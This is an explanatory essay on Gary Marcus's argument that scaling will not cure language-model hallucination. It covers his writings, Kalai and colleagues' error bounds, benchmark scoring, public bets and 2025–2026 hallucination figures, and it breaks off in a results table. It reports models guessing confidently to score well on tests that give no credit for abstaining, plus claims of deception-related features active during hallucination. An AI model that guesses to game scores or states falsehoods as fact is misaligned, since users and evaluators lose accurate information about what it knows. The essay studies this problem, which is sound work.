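# Gary Marcus's argument that scaling will not cure language model hallucination

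## What Marcus claims and how the claim developed

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that this technology produces falsehoods because of the way it works, that making it bigger will not stop them, and that reliable artificial intelligence (AI) needs different kinds of components. He told the physicist Brian Greene in a World Science Festival interview, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, that his doctoral research compared children learning the English past tense with the neural networks of the day. He later founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

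### Language models, hallucination and scale

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected, adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text. To write an answer, the model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A network trained only on this prediction task is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and the public uses that version.

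A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Marcus's usual example, recounted in Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings*, dates from 2023, when a user named Tim Spalding asked ChatGPT for a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet. ChatGPT's answer included a pet chicken called Henrietta, but Marcus owns no chicken. He suspects that the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a children's book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, though nobody has traced the error to its cause. The wording of the request also mattered, because it assumed that Marcus had a pet and ChatGPT's answer followed that assumption. ChatGPT could instead have replied that it had no information about a pet, which researchers call abstention.

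In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, a newsletter post of May 2025, Marcus compares a language model's output to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made story. A biography has blanks for nationality, profession and famous works, and the model fills each with words that tend to appear in similar contexts. His second example is an AI-written biography of Harry Shearer, an actor from Los Angeles, that called him British, misnamed his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* and said he appeared in *Jaws*. Marcus says the model called Shearer British because words for entertainers often occur near the word "British". He argues that the model lacks a database of records to consult and a world model, meaning an explicit, updatable record of what exists and how things behave.

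The industry has relied mainly on scaling to improve language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described "scaling laws", in which prediction improved in a regular way as they added training text, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Pure scaling means adding these three things without changing the design. Marcus defines it almost the same way in *CONFIRMED*, a post from late 2024, as more data and more computing "without making fundamental architectural changes". This restriction is important to his argument because it means that improvements from letting a model search the web, or from teaching it to abstain, do not count as successes for pure scaling.

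### From *The Algebraic Mind* to the restatement of 2026

Marcus says in *CONFIRMED* that he first described hallucinations in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a book about the small neural networks of the 1990s. He argued there that people seem to do a kind of mental algebra and can apply a rule to cases quite unlike any they have met, whereas the networks he tested failed on cases too far from their training examples. He concluded that a machine with human abilities would also need symbol manipulation, which means computing by explicit rules over variables, as algebra, databases and ordinary programs do. Systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation are now called neurosymbolic AI. Marcus therefore had a diagnosis and a remedy by 2001, but he added the argument about scale only after the industry bet on it.

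In *Deep Learning*, a critique of the many-layered neural networks that had by then taken over the field, Marcus (2018) wrote that the approach "may well be approaching a wall". He suggested in the abstract that other techniques must supplement deep learning if the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-level abilities.

The following year Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Rebooting AI*, subtitled *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. It appeared three years before ChatGPT. On language and trust, its lasting contribution is the phrase "gullibility gap", for people's readiness to credit a machine with more intelligence than it has. Marcus told Greene that they should have called it the ELIZA effect, after the 1960s program that passed for a therapist by matching keywords. According to a review in JPT,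 a petroleum engineers' magazine, Marcus and Davis wanted AI to be more human-like so that it would perform better, and had no interest in simulating a person. Shortform's study guide credits the book with an account of "AI hallucination", but the guide is discussing neural-network errors in places such as airport control towers and self-driving cars, and the word may well be Shortform's own. None of these points amounts to a claim that larger language models will keep making things up.

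That claim took shape in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, in Marcus's essay for Nautilus magazine, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He wrote that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument" and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He said truthfulness was among the measures on which larger models had begun to falter. The essay does not use the word "hallucination", but it gives an example of one, in which an OpenAI system attributed to "some experts" the belief that eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, replied that nothing was hitting a wall, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025).

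Marcus has since described the essay in more than one way. In *CONFIRMED* he put hallucination and abstraction at its centre. He told the interviewer in Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and he repeated this on X, adding the need for symbolic tools. The text is consistent with all of these descriptions, but they are different predictions, because a system could fall well short of AGI and still get its facts right.

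On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee, alongside Altman. He described fabrication as part of the "inherent unreliability of current systems" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). His example was a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He also warned that the more often this happens, the more easily anyone can deny anything, and said a lawyer had told him that defendants were already starting to dismiss genuine evidence as made up. When a senator brought up accuracy, Altman replied that the models "are getting more accurate over time" and that users understand they have to check.

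Marcus asked mostly for institutions. He wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, as well as a cabinet-level agency, an international body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and disclosure of what companies train their models on. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), his written answers of 13 June to the senators' follow-up questions, added licensing, watermarks, audits after release and new liability rules. Two of his requests concerned the technology itself. In the written answers, he sought research money for AI that could reason about human values "rather than simply regurgitating statistics with little comprehension". At the hearing, he told Senator John Kennedy that funding should go to making models more trustworthy, whereas the popular approach was to make them bigger. He made the case against scale only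 in passing, and he did not mention neurosymbolic AI in his opening statement.

By 2026 language models had improved so much that Marcus was defending his record. *LLMs*, a hostile opinion column by Stephen (2026), reproduces a statement of 23 May in which Marcus listed what he had and had not said. He wrote that he had never denied that scaling laws worked for a time, and had never predicted that AI progress in general would run down. He had said that "pure scaling would reach a point of diminishing returns (it did)". He credited much of the current progress to neurosymbolic tools and to the harness, the ordinary software around a model that runs its tools, checks its output and decides what happens next. Four days later Marcus (2026) called the trend "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for thirty years.

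The restatement matches the body of the earlier texts fairly well. In 2018 Marcus wanted to supplement deep learning, and in 2022 he wanted hybrids that kept it. The restatement matches the headlines less well. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" refers to deep learning in general rather than pure scaling, so readers had some reason to take it as a verdict on the whole approach. His timing was also early by his own later account. In 2022 he thought diminishing returns might already be near, but in *CONFIRMED* he wrote that he first saw direct evidence of them in April 2024. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in between, and around the end of 2024 he told Freethink that "nothing is really much better than GPT-4".

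None of the lines that Stephen quotes mentions hallucination. This is a gap because a flattening curve is evidence about how fast models improve, and a model can still hallucinate whether it improves slowly or quickly.

### Four claims

Marcus tends to pack several claims into one sentence. In *CONFIRMED*, for instance, he wrote that hallucination has no principled solution in systems that deal only in the statistics of language, with no explicit facts and no explicit tools for reasoning over them. That is a diagnosis, a forecast and a prescription together. It helps to pull out four claims and give them names:

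1. The mechanism claim: hallucination follows from how language models generalise.
2. The scaling claim: pure scaling will not remove it.
3. The reliability claim: in practice, rates have not fallen enough to make models trustworthy.
4. The remedy claim: the cure needs symbolic components.

Marcus gives the plainest version of the mechanism claim in *Humans versus Machines*. He writes that true and false sentences come from the same process of reconstructing likely words, so some errors would remain "even with perfect data". Even if he is right, very little follows about how many errors there will be. Computer memory has stray errors for physical reasons that no manufacturer can eliminate, but banks still keep their accounts on it because the errors are rare and extra circuitry corrects most of them. The mechanism claim could therefore be true even if the reliability claim is false.

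Read strictly, the mechanism claim implies the scaling claim, because if some errors would remain even with perfect data, more data cannot eliminate them all. But hardly anyone needs a model that never hallucinates. If hallucinations cluster where the training text is thin, a large enough model with enough text might make them too rare to matter to a hospital or a law firm. The scaling claim would then be false for practical purposes, even though the mechanism remained. The scaling claim could also be true without the mechanism claim. Models may make things up mainly because developers' tests reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Bigger models would then go on guessing, but better scoring would fix the problem without symbolic methods.

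In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Marcus's view of scaling in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He asked why, if OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 20% on an ideal test of reasoning and its successor GPT-3 scored 40%, some later model shouldn't score 100%. The numbers are made up and the subject is reasoning, but the same argument applies to hallucination. Models with high error rates today could have low ones at a larger size, so Marcus could be right that current models are unreliable and wrong that scaling won't fix them. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never claimed to prove anything. He was weighing evidence, and scaling had already had an unusually well-funded trial. Two years later, in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, he put the burden of proof on the other side, writing that nobody had ever offered a principled argument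 that scaling would solve hallucinations. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scaling must eliminate hallucinations, but it gives no reason to think scaling can't make them rare.

Only the reliability claim is about models of a particular time. In his May 2025 post, Marcus cited a study in which models hallucinated on 15% to 60% of 60 questions, even though the testers had given them the news articles containing the answers. Such a figure may be right for the models of early 2025 but wrong for those of late 2026. It also doesn't establish why the models hallucinate. Altman's reply in the Senate addressed only this claim, since models can become more accurate through scale, further training or better tools.

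Marcus has separated the remedy from his other claims. "Even if I'm wrong", he told Freethink after making the case for hybrids, the money spent on scaling has not made hallucinations go away. The cure might be training in abstention or an untried neural design, in which case the other three claims could all be true and the remedy claim false. His claims for the remedy also vary in strength. On X he wrote that neurosymbolic tools "have to be part of the solution". Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make the weaker claim that such approaches are the most promising path, and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes them as a starting point and "not a panacea".

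The remedy claim is in tension with the reliability claim. Marcus told Greene that the harness "is really symbolic AI", and that the most impressive system he had seen was Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that has such a harness. If harnesses make AI systems trustworthy, the reliability claim will become false of those systems because the remedy claim was true, and the scaling claim will be unaffected.

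## Why Marcus thinks hallucination is built in

### How an American actor became British

Marcus argues that a model would fill the Mad Libs-style blank for Harry Shearer's nationality with "British" because of how the network represents names. The name "Harry Shearer" corresponds to a position in a space of many dimensions, and names that appear in similar sentences have nearby positions. The names near Shearer's belong to actors, comedians and musicians, many of them British, so "British actor" is a likely continuation. The model got the blank for famous works partly right because Shearer's name and *This Is Spinal Tap* often appear together in text. On this account, the model filled both blanks from these associations, without consulting a record of Shearer.

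Marcus inferred this from the output without inspecting the model, and other explanations also fit. Shearer plays an English bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*, so the word "British" probably occurs near his name fairly often. The model may have mixed him up with his character rather than with other entertainers. Under either explanation, the model relied on an association where a record would have given the right answer, and Marcus's argument depends only on that. He explains invented citations similarly, saying that a model reproduces the form of a reference correctly but fills in a title, a journal and page numbers that only look right.

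In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus names three causes of hallucination. Language models cannot tell truth from falsehood, they have no reasoning process that guarantees correct inferences, and they cannot check their own output. The Shearer biography can illustrate all three. Nothing in the model marked "actor" as true and "British" as false. Text about Shearer's childhood in Los Angeles did not produce the inference that he is American. And nothing compared the draft with his Wikipedia page, where most of the facts were easy to find. The missing check is probably the easiest to fix, since ordinary software outside the network could do it.

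The three causes rest on a theory of generalisation from *The Algebraic Mind*, in which Marcus argued that people represent individuals separately from kinds and that the neural networks of the time did not. Such a network represents a person as a set of features, like "entertainer" or "musician", and uses the same features for everyone who has them. When it learns a fact about one person, it adjusts connections that it also uses for similar people, so it can wrongly apply the fact to them. The shared features also let it handle an unfamiliar person by treating them like similar people. Marcus therefore holds that the process that lets models generalise also creates hallucinations. A database, he noted in Nautilus, can instead keep records of particular individuals and their properties, and a programmer can change one person's address without changing anyone else's.

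The theory concerned small networks, and today's models do store separate facts about many people. For example, they rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong. So the blurring is a matter of degree and could in principle shrink as networks grow.

### The evidence on scale in 2022

In the Nautilus essay, Marcus gave two reasons for doubting that scaling would be enough. The first was that the scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which he argued is not the same as comprehension. The difference matters for hallucination because a prediction score averages over all words. Most words in a biography follow from grammar and genre, and only a few depend on facts about the person, so a model's average score can improve a lot while its factual accuracy improves less. Marcus's second reason was that the scaling laws are observations, which might stop holding.

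Marcus also had an empirical reason. He drew on a paper from DeepMind when he said that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, and he cited one from Google as showing that they become more fluent but "no more trustworthy". Both papers are more favourable to scale than his essay suggests.

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher and five smaller versions. They trained all six on the same amount of the same text, so differences between them mostly reflect size. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Several earlier model families, including GPT-3, had seemed to do worse on it as they grew, but the Gopher models improved. After ten sample questions with answers, the 1.4-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 22.0% of the time, the 7.1-billion-parameter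 model 22.9%, and the full-sized Gopher 43.7%. Without the samples, the gain was smaller, from 21.7% to 29.5%. A later note in *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the test, reports that scores in other new families began to rise with size again among the largest models, although fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and retrieval appeared to raise scores more efficiently.

Another result from Rae and colleagues supports Marcus's argument more strongly, though he did not single it out. They gave the models factual claims and asked whether each was supported, refuted, or impossible to settle with the information available. Larger models were better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, and Gopher reached 78%. But at telling refuted claims from unsettled ones, performance stopped improving at about one billion parameters. The models acquired more facts as they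 grew but did not get better at recognising which facts they lacked. Rae and colleagues also found smaller gains from size in mathematics, logic and common sense, as the essay said.

The Google paper was Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, which described a family of models built for conversation. Its measure of factual grounding was the share of responses making claims about the world that authoritative sources could support. Human raters judged 784 responses from each model, with these results:

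| Parameters | Base model | Fine-tuned, with outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45% | 53% |
| 8 billion | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| 137 billion | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The base models became better grounded as they grew, so "no more trustworthy" is too strong. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that scale alone improved grounding and safety less than conversational quality. The table shows that scaling was also slow compared with the alternatives, since the 8-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning and outside sources beat a base model seventeen times its size. Outside sources accounted for only part of the gain. At the largest size, fine-tuning for quality and safety raised the grounding figure from 57.9% to 67.9%, and teaching the model to query a search system, a calculator and a translator added about five more points.

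Thoppilan and colleagues also gave an explanation close to Marcus's, attributing plausible falsehoods to language models' capacity to generalize rather than just memorize. In one conversation, LaMDA first drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo shows. The system then searched for the two names, found no support, and replaced the claim with a sourced one about her training in Japanese flower arrangement. The researchers added that increasing model size could never be a complete answer because some facts change, such as the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age, and no amount of memorized text can keep them current.

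These results come from models nearly five years old, and a trend across three or six models cannot show what happens in much larger ones. To establish that scaling can't remove hallucination, Marcus needs an argument that holds for models of any size.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a result of this kind. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, considered a base model trained on text that contains no errors at all, and compared two tasks. In generation, the model writes a statement, which is either valid or an error. In classification, the model receives a statement and has to sort it as valid or not. Half of these statements come from the valid text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model can do the sorting because it assigns every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the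 probability is above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues showed that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. If possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated, both subtracted terms are close to zero, so a model that missorts 10% of statements will produce errors at least about 20% of the time. Ordinary training pushes δ down because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

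Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them does not help predict the next. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if many people's birthdays appear once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model will have to make those up.

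Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%. The full formula subtracts about half a point because each question has two acceptable replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, and another 1.5 points for chance variation in the sample. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only one million statements, the allowance for chance rises to nearly 12 points and the minimum error rate drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also described a calibrated method that errs only about 20% of the time with 100 million statements, so the bound is close to the best possible.

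The proof needs several assumptions. Each birthday must be independent of everything else the model could learn, with one correct date in one format. The training text must be free of errors, and users' questions must resemble the questions in it. Kalai and colleagues call that resemblance unrealistic but expect even more errors without it. The most important assumption is calibration. Suppose the training text gives a date for nine birthday questions in ten, and a model replies "I don't know" to all of them. This model never makes an error, but it predicts the text badly, with a δ of 0.9. The guaranteed minimum error rate then falls below zero, so the proof no longer guarantees any errors.

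The theorem supports Marcus's conclusion that some errors would remain even with perfect data. It also supports his argument about scale, because training a bigger network on the same text doesn't change the singleton rate. More text helps where it repeats facts that used to be rare, but it also introduces new people who appear only once. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), likewise explains that spelling errors disappear with scale because spelling has patterns, whereas no pattern predicts a pet's birthday.

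The proof gives less support to his explanation. It does not depend on next-word prediction or neural networks, and it covers any method that learns a calibrated distribution from examples, including one built from symbols. The birthday result also cannot account for the Shearer biography, because a well-known actor's nationality appears in many places. The singleton rate for such facts is near zero, so the theorem does not rule out a model that gets them all right.

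Errors like that must have another cause, and here Kalai's team comes closer to Marcus. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss invented references. Web pages, CVs and other papers all mention publications, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for making references up. The team suggests that the cause could be a poor model, one that represents this type of fact badly, and concedes that a neural network is less reliable here than a database of titles compiled from its training data. Marcus said much the same about Shearer. But the team doesn't prove this explanation or derive a minimum error rate from it, and a better network might represent such facts well.

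### Guessing and abstention

Kalai's team nevertheless denies that hallucination is inevitable for anything except a base model. Their counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is an odd example to use against Marcus, since databases and calculators are symbolic components, but the argument does not depend on them. Any model that abstains whenever it is unsure avoids these errors, and training after the base stage can teach it to abstain, though this makes it less well calibrated.

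*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the persistence of hallucination largely to tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has none, so guessing gives a higher expected score. Of the ten prominent tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that developers often train models on human ratings, which also encourages guessing because raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

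OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks the older model higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors. If each error subtracted a point, it would score −51 and the newer model −4. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the standard tests to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of three points, for example, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

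None of this supports scaling, and the proposed cure is not pure scaling either. OpenAI argues that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that has no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has some ability must estimate how confident to be.

But better scoring will help only if models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Marcus's claim that models do not know truth from falsehood implies that they can't.

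### What models can tell about their own answers

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander compares a model to a pupil who has to write an essay on the cotton gin without having studied. A made-up essay has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of being right, which is better than leaving the page blank, but most pupils would be too embarrassed to hand it in. Embarrassment doesn't hold a model back, and its training consists of guessing the next word trillions of times. Alexander therefore thinks we need to explain why models ever decline to make things up. His explanation is that companies train them to do it less after the base stage.

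His strongest claim is that the model is aware of what it is doing. He writes that when researchers look inside a model during a hallucination, they find active features related to deception. He gives no source, and this is weak evidence that models know they are guessing, because such features might also respond to fiction or role-play.

A model's probabilities are better evidence. A base model that has no idea of someone's birthday can spread its probability over all 365 dates, which accurately represents its ignorance. Readers can't see that ignorance when a program picks one date and prints it. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding some answers over others. Kalai and colleagues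 also cite work showing that activity inside models carries signals about whether an answer is accurate.

For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether models can use such signals. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models of late 2025. In one part of the experiment, they added a sentence to each question offering partial credit for abstaining. Half credit creates the same incentive as deducting a point for each error and giving zero for abstaining. When the questions offered half credit, the models scored better on the scale with that deduction. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. The models also abstained more as the credit increased, which could hardly have helped them without some information about which answers were likely to be wrong. But they still answered far too often. When the credit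 was 75% or 90%, equivalent to deducting three or nine points for an error, all four had negative scores on the scale with deductions, while a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored zero.

The same experiment bears on Marcus's claim that models cannot check their own work. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed, and counted a disagreement as an abstention. The check used no database. Their scores imply that GPT-5's error rate fell from 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Errors also fell by about two thirds for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that makes the same mistake twice still passes the check, and Marcus could reply that an outside procedure ran it and that the model would not have done it unprompted. Still, a system that can remove most of its errors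 by comparing its own answers is not incapable of checking its work.

Marcus overstates two of the causes he gives for hallucination. Models have some information about how reliable their answers are, and they can use it to catch errors, but in late 2025 they were still badly overconfident. His claim about inference is harder to assess here because recalling a birthday or a nationality takes almost no reasoning.

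Hallucination is built into base models in a strong sense, because a well-calibrated base model of any size will state falsehoods about rare, patternless facts. Kalai's theorem establishes this more firmly than Marcus's account of Shearer does. In the models people actually use, hallucination is built in only as a tendency that later training has to counteract. Kalai and colleagues call hallucination a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". That is too generous if the training objective is the one that makes something a language model. But they are right that no known theorem rules out training the tendency down to a very low level, provided developers accept more abstentions, which leave users without an answer.

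## Whether hallucination rates are falling: Marcus against the lab leaders

If training can reduce hallucination, the reliability claim depends on how much developers have actually reduced it. For several years Marcus and his opponents argued about this mostly through mockery, examples and offers of bets. Altman's remark about mediocre sceptics was part of a wider reaction to the 2022 essay. Marcus recalls that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman openly mocked its title, and that Elon Musk was still making fun of it in 2024.

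### Do newer models fix the published errors?

Scott Alexander had noticed that newer models stopped making most of the mistakes Marcus listed for older ones. In June 2022, for *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten, he tested the latest version of GPT-3 on nine of Marcus's prompts that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 had given the total as five, while the newer model answered "three". GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", and the newer model continued it with "Greek". Alexander scored the newer model between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including one where it had said that a teaspoon of grape juice killed the drinker, and scored the newer version four and a half out of six.

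In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but saw "zero qualitative change". His co-author Davis noted that Alexander had rerun only the prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not detect new mistakes on prompts it had got right. The models' output is also partly random, so even an unchanged model would get some of the failed prompts right on a second try. Davis ran all the questions from his and Marcus's 2020 article and found a much smaller improvement, with some backsliding.

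Alexander credited size in his title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, but his test did not isolate its effect. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and that training may account for much of the gain.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis, given a day with GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 66% chance that some language model before 2030 would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. Marcus replied with a forecast about the remedy. He gave an 80% chance that AI would need symbol manipulation, compared with the 34% he took from Alexander's figures. When GPT-4 arrived, the post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it succeeded on 15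 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, so this test too covered only old failures.

Most of these prompts test reasoning, and only a few test factual recall. Still, the exchange shows why neither man could settle the matter with examples. If error rates are falling but remain above zero, old mistakes will keep disappearing and a determined critic will keep finding new ones.

### Forecasts and wagers

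Altman made his forecast in New Delhi in June 2023, when Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, asked him about hallucinated ingredients. As O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt ...*, Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", so by mid-2025 at the latest, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then.

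The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz reports in *AI gets accurate* that Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this. Marcus later posted that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that is wrong 20% of the time, a standard Marcus thought absurdly lax for news, biography or medical information.

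In May 2025, Marcus told the news agency AFP that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, had bet him "any amount of money" in 2023 that hallucinations would go away in three months (*Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, The Star). Marcus said he offered $100,000 and Hoffman wouldn't take it.

Hoffman's published words are more modest. He told TIME in September 2023 that he would bet "any sum of money" on getting hallucinations down to the "human-expert rate within months". Business Insider's *Reid Hoffman backs 'blitzscaling' AI for the 'elevation of humanity'* (2023) reported the remark at the time, and Marcus quoted it in full in *ChatGPT at age two*. Hoffman was forecasting that models would err about as often as experts, not that they would never err, and he did not mention three months. Marcus may be describing a separate conversation,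 but if he means the TIME interview, he has overstated the forecast.

Altman was wrong that people would stop talking about hallucination. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI still called it a fundamental challenge for all large language models. Suleyman's forecast is hard to score because the 20% mark isn't tied to a named test. GPT-5 missed it on SimpleQA's hard factual questions, but a model can easily meet it on simpler ones. Marcus was also imprecise. In November 2024 he wrote that hallucinations "may have declined", but also that on factuality "we are still pretty much where we were when ChatGPT first came out".

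Hoffman's standard raises the question of how often people get things wrong. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told journalists that models probably hallucinate less than humans do, though in more surprising ways. Marcus addresses comparisons of this kind in *Humans versus Machines*, where he lists reasons why people say false things, including lying, misremembering and failing to think, and argues that a model's errors come from a different process. He adds that AGI is meant to reason reliably, so human failings don't excuse a machine's. Elsewhere he has said he never met anyone who made up something as outlandish as Henrietta the chicken, except as a joke.

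Amodei's claim is about how often models hallucinate and Marcus's is about why, so they could both be right. But the cause matters in practice because it affects whether anyone catches the error. An editor has some idea which facts a human writer tends to get wrong, but would not think to check for an invented pet. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that better models would still fail, probably on obscure points where readers were less likely to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* similarly reported in May 2026 that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that users were missing plausible false citations and errors in mostly correct summaries.

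Marcus did eventually find someone to bet with. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins Marcus gives $2,000 to one of his. Three tasks mention fabrication directly:

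- summarising a new film without making up anything that didn't happen;
- writing biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations;
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.

Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the tasks, but not if it fails all three of these. Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten. The bet has more than a year to run, and a panel of judges will decide it. The bet will not test the scaling claim, because its terms don't exclude systems that use search engines, databases or other symbolic tools.

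### The reversal of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, seemed to show hallucination getting worse. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Marcus cited the increase as evidence against the companies' optimism.

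The system card also reported accuracy of 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini. If both sets of figures are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. So o3 gave more right answers than o1 and more wrong ones, because it answered more often. OpenAI explained o4-mini's poor result partly by its size, since smaller models know less about the world, which implies that scale helps.

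Hallucination rates fell again with GPT-5, released that August. OpenAI reported a significant drop, especially when the model reasoned before answering. On SimpleQA, however, GPT-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini only because it declined to answer more often.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's April 2026 results on AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. The two figures cannot both be shares of all the questions, since they add up to 143%.

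The test has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* explains that the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. Those three categories made up 43% of GPT-5.5's results, and 86% of 43% is about 37%. So GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and abstained or was partly right on another 6%.

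The same article gives hallucination rates and index scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not their accuracy. The index seems to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, since 57 minus 37 gives GPT-5.5's score of 20. If so, Opus 4.7's index of 26 and rate of 36% imply that it got about 46% right and 20% wrong. The same calculation gives the table's right and wrong percentages for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

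| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
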